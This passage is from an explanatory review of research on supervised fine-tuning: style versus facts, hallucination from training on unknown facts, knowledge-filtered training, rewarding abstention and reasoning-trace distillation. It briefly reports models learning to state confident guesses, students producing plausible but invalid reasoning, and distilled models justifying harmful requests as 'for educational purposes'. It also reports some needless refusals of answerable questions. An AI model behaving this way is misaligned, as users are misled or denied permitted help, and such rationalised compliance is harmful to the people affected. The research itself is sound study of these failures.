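The pretrained models needed long programs to reach their best scores. Olmo 3 7B needed about 600 kilobytes for maths and 3 megabytes for following instructions, and SmolLM3 needed 6.2 gigabytes for maths. After post-training, making the program longer than about 1 kilobyte had little effect. The researchers conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach the high scores that pretraining made possible.

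The 6.2 gigabytes probably exaggerates the difference. That is roughly the size of all SmolLM3's weights, so the program seems to have contained a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. The researchers put the maths training data at only about 4 megabytes. In principle, a program containing that data and the training code could recreate the same weights, and it would be more than a thousand times shorter.

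Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the models' post-training included training data for both tests, so they had practised the kinds of task they were then tested on. Post-training also appears to have done more than make existing abilities easier to reach, because it raised SmolLM3's best maths score by 24 points. Some of that rise may come from a middle stage of training on another 3.2 trillion tokens, between pretraining and post-training.

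### How short counts as superficial?

The new definition makes the disagreement measurable but doesn't end it, because someone still has to choose how short the program must be and how high it must score. With a limit of 1 kilobyte, adapting Olmo 3 32B to the maths problems is superficial if the required score is 70%, but nobody has shown that it is if the required score is 78%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to pick the numbers, so they report the whole range of lengths and scores.

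No method can find the shortest program with certainty, so every measured length is an upper limit. Finding a short program proves that the task needs little added information, but failing to find one may only mean that researchers haven't thought of it yet. Chen, Perin and colleagues had earlier concluded that mathematical reasoning isn't superficial, because training only a model's output layer gave poor results. Vergara-Browne and colleagues then found shorter programs that did much better on the same problems.

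The paper gives no good way to estimate how long a program would have to be to do a task without a model. Its method therefore can't measure how much information a model contains about the task, and has to rely on the assumption that the task would be complex without the model.

A further difficulty for anyone training a model on expert conversations is that a short program can contain new knowledge. A ten-digit phone number takes up 34 bits at most. A doctor's correction to a dangerous dose could fit in a few dozen bits, while a description of the doctor's bedside manner might take thousands. "Superficial" in this sense means that fine-tuning adds little information, which could be style or content.

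The tasks in these experiments also have answers that a program can check. Nobody has measured the complexity of choosing the right question to ask a pupil who says that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99. That would first require an agreed way to score the choice.

### Where in the network fine-tuning acts

Researchers have also looked inside models to see what fine-tuning changes. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last layers are closest to the choice of the next word. If fine-tuning mostly changed these last layers, it might seem to change the model's style but not its knowledge.

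Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the last layers change most. They compared base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters to versions trained further with SFT alone. For the largest model, they measured how similarly the two versions represented the same texts, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. Similarity stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last. In a 13-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning changed the weights of the final layer about twice as much as those of the early layers.

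But the layers that change most aren't necessarily the best ones to train. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the GSM8K problems when Zhao and colleagues put all the LoRA weights into one block of middle layers, compared with 28% when they spread the weights over every layer. A 1-billion-parameter model solved 13.5% when only its top layers were trained, compared with 19% when all layers were trained. Maths training therefore seems to need changes in layers well before the output.

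The middle layers' advantage was only about 3 points in the two largest models, and the best choice of layers varied from model to model. Picking the best block after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its advantage. The researchers also swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models, but the effects they report on a general knowledge test are between 0.001 and 0.003, too small to support much of a conclusion.

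*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that how much fine-tuning appears to change a model's internals can depend on the measuring tool. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared its activations, the numbers that pass between layers, before and after. Their cosine similarity never fell below 0.96. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or pattern. After training on a logic task, the similarity of the features in a late layer was 0.557.

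Fine-tuning also disturbed features that had no obvious connection with the task. After maths training, five of the twenty affected features that Chopra examined in the late layer concerned computer code. This is a small sample, and a language model labelled the features. The model under study was small and already instruction-tuned, so these results may not apply to a base model. The autoencoder had also learned its features from the original model, so some of the drop may have occurred because it fits the fine-tuned model less well.

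Neither study can show whether the model gained knowledge. A large change in a late layer could reflect a new tone or a new fact, and a small change in a middle layer could make the model use something it learned in pretraining.

### What the demonstrations contain

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose separating the two by what the base model could already do. Post-training elicits an ability if it makes the model more likely to do something it could already do in practice, and creates one if it lets the model do something it couldn't. Almost every sequence of words has some tiny probability under a base model, so Li and Liu ask whether the model could produce the behaviour in a realistic number of attempts.

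For SFT, the important quantity is how much more common a reply y to a prompt x is in the demonstrations than in the base model's own output:

$$\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose experienced tutors respond to a certain mistake with "What is 6 times 9?" half the time, and the base model does so once in 1,000 attempts. Matching the tutors would make the question 500 times as likely. That is a large change, but the base model can already produce the question, and 1,000 sampled replies have a 63% chance of including it at least once. As the base model's probability approaches zero, the ratio between the two rates grows without limit, and we can no longer say that training makes an existing behaviour more common.

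Li and Liu distinguish four situations:

| Before training, the base model | What training has to do |
|---|---|
| Often behaves as desired | Make the behaviour reliable |
| Does so rarely, but often enough to find by repeated sampling | Make a rare behaviour common |
| Can't get there because it would need a series of unlikely steps | Guide the model through the steps, for example with search, tools or feedback on each one |
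| Never does so in practice | Supply new information or abilities |

The first two are elicitation, and the others are closer to creation. The boundaries depend on how many attempts the researcher allows, so this approach requires choosing that number, much like choosing a program length. Li and Liu present an argument but no experiments.

Repeated sampling can also make a base model look more capable than it is. A model that guesses whole numbers between 1 and 100 at random will almost certainly produce any particular answer, such as 56, at least once in 1,000 attempts. A model that generates random questions for pupils will also sometimes produce the right one. To show that the base model could already choose questions well, a researcher would need to check that its questions suit different pupils more often than they would by chance.

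Li and Liu's most useful point for expert conversations is that the SFT loss only trains the model to make the demonstrations more likely, wherever they came from. The formula is the same for casual chat, an expert's worked solutions or the successful results of a long computer search. Li and Liu therefore object to the common view that SFT can only imitate while reinforcement learning discovers. SFT can pass on behaviour that the base model would never have produced, provided that the demonstrations contain it. If they don't, the loss gives the model no way to find it.

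Raghavendra and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3 8B with the same method and the same number of examples, but one solved three times as many maths problems as the other. Gudibande and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they trained LLaMA on general ChatGPT conversations and on short factual answers. Tutoring transcripts would likewise give a model more to learn from during SFT if they also recorded how the tutor interpreted each mistake.

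## Can fine-tuning teach facts as well as it teaches tone?

Developers often hear that fine-tuning works well for changing a model's style but poorly for adding new facts. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, tested both claims on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and then looked for the cause of the difference.

### Ten tones and 259 articles

To teach tone, the researchers started with 1,500 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot about food, films and other everyday subjects. A language model rewrote the chatbot's lines in ten tones, including formal, sarcastic, melancholic and condescending. The researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each tone on 500 to 700 of the rewritten exchanges. All ten models then answered the same new prompts, and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, matched the ten replies to the ten tones.

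The judge matched 96.3% of the replies correctly and got all ten right in 94.7% of trials. Guessing would match one reply in ten on average (the paper gives 30%, apparently by mistake). In the few trials with errors, about seven of the ten matches were wrong, so the judge may have mixed up the numbering rather than confused two similar tones. The tones were also exaggerated, which made them much easier to tell apart than those of two patient tutors. In the training data, the informal chatbot calls pineapple on pizza "the ultimate food fight", and the melancholic one says it stirs memories of simpler times.

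To teach facts, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on the full text of 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024. Gemini's training data ended in November 2023, so it couldn't have included these events. One question was about the heat index in Iba, in the Philippines, on 28 April 2024, which was 53 °C. The fine-tuned models answered only 11% of such questions correctly.

The two experiments differ in more than whether they teach style or knowledge. Every exchange in the sarcastic training set demonstrates the same tone, so the model gets hundreds of examples of it. The articles contain hundreds of separate facts, many of them numbers, and may state each one only once. The tone test also used the same kind of prompt as the training, while the knowledge test used exam questions, which look little like the encyclopedia articles the model was trained on.

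Zhao and colleagues also doubt that there is a clear line between teaching style and teaching facts. A model can learn to write in British English, then to write as a British person, then to play an athlete who competes for England at the World Cup, and then to act as if England had won. The first is a style and the last is a claim about the world, but it is hard to say where one becomes the other.

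### What makes a fact hard to teach

The researchers then varied these differences separately, using invented facts. They gave six tests to each of nearly 700 fine-tuned models, which they count as about 4,000 experiments.

| What varied | Options | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of facts | 20, 200 or 4,000 | Lower with more facts |
| Type of fact | Numbers, categories or emotions | Lowest for numbers |
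| Subject | Real, fictional, or a persona for the model to play | Little difference |
| Training format | Questions and answers, longer conversations, role-play, articles or worked reasoning | Usually highest for questions and answers, among the lowest for articles |
| Test | Direct, conversational or role-play questions, two ways of completing an article, or reasoning problems | Generally low for reasoning problems |

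Each fact had an equally plausible alternative version. For example, a fictional referee showed 317 yellow cards in his career in one version and 305 in the other. The researchers allowed about 10,000 characters of training text per fact in every format. They kept only test questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five when the information was in its prompt, so failures after fine-tuning weren't due to impossible questions.

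Models trained on questions and answers did better than models trained on articles, even on tests that involved completing an article, although base models are pretrained on far more articles than quizzes. This fits with the 2023 experiment in which training on short questions and answers raised LLaMA's score on Natural Questions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model has trouble retrieving a fact from the middle of a document it has memorised.

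The models nearly always gave a number of the right order of magnitude, but it was usually well off. One wrote that a campaign had 912 donors when the correct number was 578. The researchers have no convincing explanation for this difficulty with numbers.

Models also struggled to use facts they had learned. In one reasoning example, the question is how many members of parliament a diplomat could realistically meet in four years, and the answer is based on the invented fact that a certain High Commissioner met 107. Training on examples like this gave the best scores on the reasoning tests, but even those scores were low, and the same models did worse on direct questions. Models trained on direct questions could often state a fact but not apply it unprompted to a problem. This is a serious limitation for anyone training a model to copy experts, because experts are seldom asked to recite facts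 and usually have to recognise which ones matter.

The models learned about real people and things roughly as well as about a persona they were meant to play, such as a park ranger called Leif. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a real-world event is not fundamentally harder to teach than a writing style. Their evidence is indirect, because Leif's persona included both an enthusiastic tone and the number of miles of trail he knew, and the published comparison averages over all types of fact. Persona training also always used role-play, so the researchers could not compare personas with real-world subjects in every format.

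The usual advice, to fine-tune for tone rather than facts, holds fairly well for expert conversations. A tutor is patient in every reply, so a thousand replies contain a thousand examples of patience. The same tutor may explain a particular misconception only once among them, and the model will have to apply that explanation to a pupil's new problem. The tutor's knowledge therefore has most of the properties that make facts hard to teach by fine-tuning.

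These results come from Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, both now old models, trained with LoRA. Zhao and colleagues say their training sets contain 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the size they consider most common in practice. But at 10,000 characters per fact, only the 20-fact sets fall in that range, at roughly 50,000 tokens. The 4,000-fact sets would be closer to 10 million. Training on far more text, as Adhikary and colleagues did with textbooks, amounts to continued pretraining and might give different results.

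### How a true answer can teach guessing

A model that doesn't learn an expert's facts may still learn to talk as if it knew them. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, explained that this problem arises when the expert has information the model lacks. Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce what experts did, as in SFT on expert conversations.

Suppose doctors read a patient's blood test before replying, but the transcripts don't include the results. In 30% of conversations the doctor writes "Your iron is low", and in the other 70% "Your iron is normal". If nothing else in the conversation indicates the result, the training loss is lowest when the model gives the two sentences probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The model will then generate "Your iron is low" for 30% of patients, chosen at random, in wording as confident as that of a doctor who has read the test. Its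 replies won't include a request for the results, because the doctors never needed to ask.

Gao expresses this in one line:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here x is the expert's reply and h is the hidden information. Choosing a reply with probability P(x) is equivalent to guessing h and then replying as though the guess were an observation, without any sign to the reader that it was a guess.

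This mismatch can also occur when the expert and the model have the same information but different abilities. A tutor who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so a model that copies the tutor will use one too rarely for its own skill. A model that knows more than the expert it copies will ask for information it doesn't need.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied this reasoning to facts in a 2023 talk covered by The Decoder. Suppose a demonstration pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer, "Solo". If the base model already has this fact, the demonstration trains it to answer questions when it has the relevant facts. If it doesn't, "Solo" is one of many possible titles to the model.

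The model could reduce its loss on this one question by memorising the title. It could also reduce its loss on every question of this kind by making film titles in general more likely and "I don't know" less likely. Many such demonstrations train the model to give plausible answers without any basis for them. When a user later asks about an obscure film, the model is likely to name something, whether or not the answer is true. A confident statement that is false or has no basis is called a hallucination.

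All the demonstrations in this example are correct, but they can train the model either to be accurate or to guess, depending on what it had already learned. The people writing the answers normally can't see this. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more for this reason.

### A test with known and unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran an early test of this idea on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. To find out what the model knew, they first asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, each time recording its most likely answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the facts.

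The researchers then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them had done almost no harm.

After 50 passes through the training data, a model trained only on unknown facts had memorised all of them, but it had become much worse at answering questions whose answers the base model reliably knew. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

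A simple formula fitted the accuracy on all test questions well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here k and u are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. Suppose half the facts in the set are known and half are unknown. Once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, the formula gives an accuracy of about 41%. If training continues until the model has learned the unknown ones too, accuracy falls to about 36%.

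The damage extended to other kinds of question. For example, learning facts the model didn't know about where places are could lead to more wrong answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowing the answer.

They also tried replacing the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half of the training facts were unknown, the model trained this way answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, or about 36% of the whole test. The ordinary model answered every question and got 43% right, so it gave more correct answers overall.

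Gekhman and colleagues found that the most useful training facts were ones the base model sometimes got right. Training on these gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for training on facts it always got right. They therefore agree with the superficial alignment hypothesis that most knowledge comes from pretraining, but they argue that fine-tuning affects how well a model uses that knowledge. They tested only one model, and only on short answers.

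### Guessing or forgetting?

If a model's accuracy on facts it used to know drops from 96% to 56%, it may be forgetting them rather than learning to guess. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that new facts interfere with similar facts the model has already stored.

Researchers taught a small Qwen 2.5 model which countries many invented places were in. Some places had names built from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model knew nothing about either kind beforehand and learned both completely, so both should have encouraged guessing equally.

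After the model learned a million facts about name-like places, its accuracy on facts it had known fell by 39 points. Learning random codes lowered it by no more than 4 points, however many the model learned. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 facts, the researchers made the codes gradually more like names, and the drop grew from 2.1 to 10.3 points.

Kaplan and colleagues' explanation is that a model stores a fact about a place by linking its internal representation of the place to an answer. The representations of Bergadena and Milan are similar, so an update that links Bergadena to Greece also moves Milan a little towards Greece. The risk to an old fact rises with the number of new facts and with how much their representations overlap with the old fact's.

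This suggests a remedy called self-distillation. The researchers save a copy of the model once it has learned the answer format. During the rest of training, they add a penalty to the loss when the model's word probabilities move away from the copy's. In an experiment with real facts, accuracy on known facts fell by 2 points instead of about 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as it did without the penalty. On Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, accuracy fell by 1.7 points instead of 7.4.

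They also tried training only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between words. The model kept its old facts but learned just 1% of the new ones. That could be an advantage for a developer who wants the model to learn only an expert's manner.

The experiment with invented places is good evidence of interference, but it doesn't rule out learned guessing. It tested the model on facts it could already recall, while Schulman's argument is mainly about questions the model could never answer. The model might also have learned to guess only about things with random codes for names, which would leave its answers about real cities unaffected. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier research that supports both explanations. One study found that when a model can't answer a question, its reply imitates the replies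 in its training data to other questions it couldn't answer. Another found that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

Fine-tuning on expert conversations is probably risky under either explanation, because a specialist's facts are often new to the model and concern drugs, laws or illnesses that closely resemble ones it has already learned about.

### Training only on what the model knows

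Another approach is to remove from the demonstrations anything the model doesn't know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues call this knowledge-aligned SFT and compare four versions of it in *Stick to What You Know* (2026). They used 3,468 English prompts with answers written by volunteers, and mainly trained Qwen 3 4B, a small base model.

Two of the methods already existed. FLAME replaces the human answer with one written by the base model. UNIT-cut keeps the human answer but deletes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. Becker and colleagues added Evidence Rewrite, in which the base model drafts an answer and GPT-4o mini checks each claim against Wikipedia, then rewrites the answer using only the claims that pass.

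They also developed Recall Rewrite, which starts from the human answer and tests whether the base model can recall what is in it. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into claims and writes five questions about each claim that depends on knowledge. The base model answers every question twice. A claim passes if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. GPT-5 mini then removes the claims that fail, or replaces the whole answer with a refusal if too little is left. About 21% of the claims that depended on knowledge failed, and 302 answers became refusals.

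One human answer stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten times, the base model answered 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Recall Rewrite deleted the claim, even though it was true, and kept the rest of the answer.

The researchers asked the trained models questions about 500 varied subjects and had them write biographies of 500 people. A language model checked each claim against web pages or Wikipedia.

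| Training method | Varied subjects: claims correct | Biographies: claims correct | Biographies: number of correct claims | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

FLAME didn't help, probably because the base model trains on its own answers, which contain mistakes. Recall Rewrite gave the most accurate answers, but the model refused to write half of the biographies and made only half as many correct claims.

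Becker and colleagues also report a score that treats a refusal as fully correct. On biographies it rose from 34 to 76, but refusals account for 50 of those 76 points. A fairer comparison uses only the 248 people whom both models wrote about. For these people, the average number of true claims per biography fell from 14.7 to 10.3 with Recall Rewrite, but the number of false claims fell more, from 15.6 to 8.0.

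Most of the refusals were also sensible. For 224 of the 252 people the model refused to describe, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. One of them was Maja Jager, a Danish archer, whom the ordinary model described as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show. But the model also refused to describe Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, even though all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about it were correct.

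OLMo 3 7B, the other model tested, improved less. With Recall Rewrite, its share of correct claims rose from 37.3% to 47.3% in biographies and from 77.9% to 82.7% on varied subjects.

Recall Rewrite changes several things at once, so Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with Qwen. They built training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only which knowledge-dependent claims stayed in the answers.

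| Claims kept in the training answers | Biographies: claims correct | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|
| Only known | 51.8% | 214 |
| Half known, half unknown | 39.5% | 13 |
| Only unknown | 39.1% | 4 |

The training data for all three models included the same number of refusals, but only the model trained on known claims refused often. The guessing explanation predicts this result, because demonstrations beyond the model's knowledge would teach it to answer anyway and undo what it learns from the refusals. Forgetting could explain the extra errors but would not obviously make refusals almost disappear. However, the answers made from unknown claims were also somewhat shorter, and the experiment used only one model and one collection of prompts.

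The wider study has similar limits. Both models are small, the prompts are all single questions in English, and both factual tests cover one person or thing at a time. The rewriting also introduced some pointless refusals. For example, one demonstration answered a logic puzzle about whether someone who has eaten no food today could have eaten pizza. GPT-5 mini replaced that answer with a refusal, even though it had removed no claims.

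A cautious model doesn't have to lose so much information. Alibaba's chat version of Qwen 3 4B refused to write almost as many biographies as the Recall Rewrite model did, but it made 6,100 correct claims, 60.5% of its total. Alibaba trained it on different data and in more stages, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the training made the difference.

When applied to expert conversations, Recall Rewrite removes exactly the facts that the expert knows but the model hasn't learned. The model can then learn the expert's manner with less risk of making things up, but it has to get the expert's knowledge another way. Becker and colleagues suggest continued pretraining or letting the model look facts up. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a small set of facts could also be taught as questions and answers, perhaps with self-distillation to protect what the model has already learned,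 although neither group tested this on expert conversations.

### Rewarding a model for not answering

Gao and Schulman both expected reinforcement learning to help, because it can penalise wrong guesses directly. Reflection, an American AI company, has used it to train Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, to decline questions it would probably get wrong (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

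The company first removed SFT examples in which a model had guessed at current information it couldn't look up. It then added a small set of factual questions with replies from an earlier version of Beam, which had declined to answer about two thirds of them and answered the rest correctly. The company used Beam's replies because another model's would have reflected that model's knowledge.

During reinforcement learning, Beam received 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being correct scores p points on average, so answering scores higher than declining only when p is above 0.5. As training went on, Beam made fewer confident errors, and its accuracy on questions it could already answer correctly stayed about the same.

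Reflection states clearly that this taught Beam no new facts. The model gave fewer wrong answers but didn't give more right ones. The reward for declining also sets how sure the model has to be before it answers, and 0.5 is low for medical advice. With a reward of 0.9, a model should decline unless it is at least 90% likely to be right.

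## When does copying an expert's work pass on skill?

The 2023 copies of ChatGPT learned mostly from finished answers. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out long working before they answer, in which they try an approach, check it and go back if it fails. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace. Distillation means training a student model on a stronger teacher model's output. Distilling reasoning traces can raise a student's scores on problems with checkable answers, sometimes to the teacher's level. This is the main evidence against the view that imitation passes on only style.

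### Seventeen thousand worked solutions

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 traces for hard maths and coding problems. The table gives the results with traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba.

| Test | Student before | Student after | QwQ | Share of gap closed |
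|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.8% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 54% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 16.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| AMC 2023 (competition maths) | 67.5% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 33% |
| OlympiadBench | 47.6% | 56.7% | 58.1% | 87% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.9% | 57.9% | 59.1% | 88% |

AIME has only 30 questions and the AMC test 40, so the AMC gain is just one more correct answer. But the student improved on all five tests, and traces from DeepSeek-R1 raised its AIME score further, to 56.7%. LoRA worked about as well as full fine-tuning.

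The student's style changed at least as much as its scores. In a smaller experiment with QwQ's traces, the student's average answer to an AIME problem grew from 825 tokens to 15,902. It had never used reasoning words such as "wait" and "alternatively" on these problems, but now used them about 261 times per answer.

### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

Li and colleagues damaged a set of 4,618 correct traces in various ways and trained a new model on each version to find out which part of the traces mattered. Suppose a trace for 6 × 9 + 2 reads: "Multiply first. 6 times 9 is 54. Wait, let me check. 6 times 10 is 60, and 60 minus 6 is 54. Adding 2 makes 56." Randomising the digits makes the arithmetic wrong but leaves the check after the calculation. If the steps are shuffled instead, the arithmetic in each step is still correct, but "Wait, let me check" could come before the calculation it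 refers to.

The scores below are averages over the four maths tests. The untrained student averaged 54.2% (the paper reports 56.7%, which isn't the average of the four scores it lists).

| Traces used for training | Average score | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 66.3% | 100% |
| All with wrong final answers | 63.1% | 73% |
| No sentences containing reasoning words | 63.0% | 72% |
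| 70% of digits random | 62.0% | 64% |
| All digits random | 2.7% | none |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 16% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5% | none |
| All steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5% | none |

The paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", goes too far. Training on traces with wrong answers reduced the gain by about a quarter, and a model trained on traces with random digits throughout could hardly solve anything. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may also contain many correct steps.

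The student tolerates 70% random digits probably because the right digit is still the most common one, not because it can learn from false arithmetic. If the researchers replace each digit with probability 0.7, picking the replacement at random from 0 to 9, the right digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong one 7%. A student that can already do the sum will therefore rank the right digit first. When every digit is random, each appears 10% of the time, and the training rewards random answers.

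### Is the order of the steps style or skill?

The order of steps differs from stylistic features such as length and word choice. When Li and colleagues deleted 67% of the steps, the student picked up the teacher's manner, using reasoning words 45 times as often as before training and writing nine times as much, but its average score was 53.5%, slightly below where it started.

Checking a result or changing approach is more like a conversational move, though the model makes it within its own working. Shuffled traces contain all of these moves, but separated from the situations that called for them. After training on them, the student began more than 92% of its answers with a phrase like "Wait" or "Alternatively". But it lacked a sense of when to check, which is closer to skill, like a tutor's sense of which question to ask.

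Shuffling may also have harmed the students, because SFT on incoherent text trains a model to write incoherently. Their low scores therefore don't measure exactly how much they would have learned from the right order.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, 2026) avoided this problem by changing the subject of the traces instead of damaging them. They trained Qwen3-14B, a base model, on traces from Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. They compared this with training on maths problems, both with and without traces.

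| Training | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% |
| Maths solutions without traces | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% |
| Countdown traces | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% |
| Maths traces | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% |

Countdown involves no science or programming, so the student can't have learned facts about either from its traces. It more likely learned a way of working, such as testing an idea and abandoning it if it fails, that made better use of what it already knew. Li and colleagues' results also suggest this. Their fine-tuned students did about as well on OlympiadBench as the original models would have if scored on the best of 2 to 16 attempts, so the original models could already reach many of the solutions, but not reliably.

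The student's ability matters too. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models gained little from the same traces, or got worse, and mainly copied their length. Stronger models also became more willing to answer harmful requests when their reasoning first justified the request as, for example, "for educational purposes".

### Reasoning that only looks like reasoning

Other experiments have produced students that write like reasoning models but don't reason reliably. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small distilled models that repeated themselves or kept reconsidering until they ran out of room to answer, a pattern it calls "formalistic long-time thinking".

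In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces learn to reason at greater length on harder problems. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and six models distilled from it arithmetic, logic and everyday reasoning problems, and compared the length of each trace with the time people took on the same problem. R1's average correlation was 0.64, so it generally wrote more on problems that took people longer. The distilled models averaged 0.34, lower than the 0.53 for instruction-tuned versions of the same models that were not trained on R1's traces.

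The students had learned roughly how much R1 writes, but not when it writes more. Hu and colleagues call this superficial mimicry. However, the students also solved more problems than the instruction-tuned versions did, and the time a person needs to solve a problem may not be a good guide to how much a model needs to write.

A right answer doesn't guarantee sound working either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on a model trained on valid traces for school maths problems. The working was invalid for 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations, and for 31.6% on problems with 23. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers got almost as many final answers right as models trained on correct traces (79.3% compared with 82.0%), but produced far fewer correct traces (21.6% compared with 60.0%).

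Researchers disagree about how much valid traces help. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found that models trained on corrupted or irrelevant traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones, and often better. But in the school maths experiment, clean traces substantially improved accuracy on problems harder than those in the training data. A sound explanation matters in its own right for a tutor, because the pupil has to learn from the working as well as the answer.

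A student's similarity to its teacher is also a poor guide to its skill. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32-billion-parameter student trained on Claude's records of fixing software bugs. The student shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use in its successful attempts and 19.3% in its failed ones.

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found that models trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 reached a much lower training loss than models trained on traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but did worse on reasoning tests. Removing traces that kept branching off in new directions improved the results. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), which studies models that work through a computer's command line, also found that training loss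 predicted performance poorly. Its explanation is that a teacher model that is hard to imitate may be doing something the student can't yet do.

### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

In early 2025, Chu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) and summed up their results as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". The SFT models did well on tasks like those in training, but failed when the researchers changed the rules slightly.

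In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of this failure to the training prompts. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on small one-box puzzles with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then renamed the commands, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4, and explained the change in the prompt.

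| Training | Original puzzles | Renamed commands (three versions) | Larger puzzles with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves alone | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on moves, varied commands | 91% | 84% to 92% | 9% |
| SFT on traces | 100% | 22% to 80% | 28% |
| SFT on traces, varied commands | 100% | 97% to 100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55% to 76% | 10% |

The model trained on moves alone could still play. When told to use numbers for its commands but scored on the original words, it succeeded 93% of the time. The commands had never changed during training, so it had learned to ignore that part of the prompt. Varying the commands in training fixed this, but only the traces helped with harder puzzles.

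The traces used for the best SFT result came from another model, Qwen3 8B, after it had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same puzzles. SFT passed on a skill that reinforcement learning had improved, which is roughly what we would expect from Li and Liu's argument about demonstrations.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons also gave SFT too little data. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on maths and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem. SFT did about as well as reinforcement learning when it was given the same number of attempts. That came to about 138,000 attempts, including 98,000 with wrong answers.

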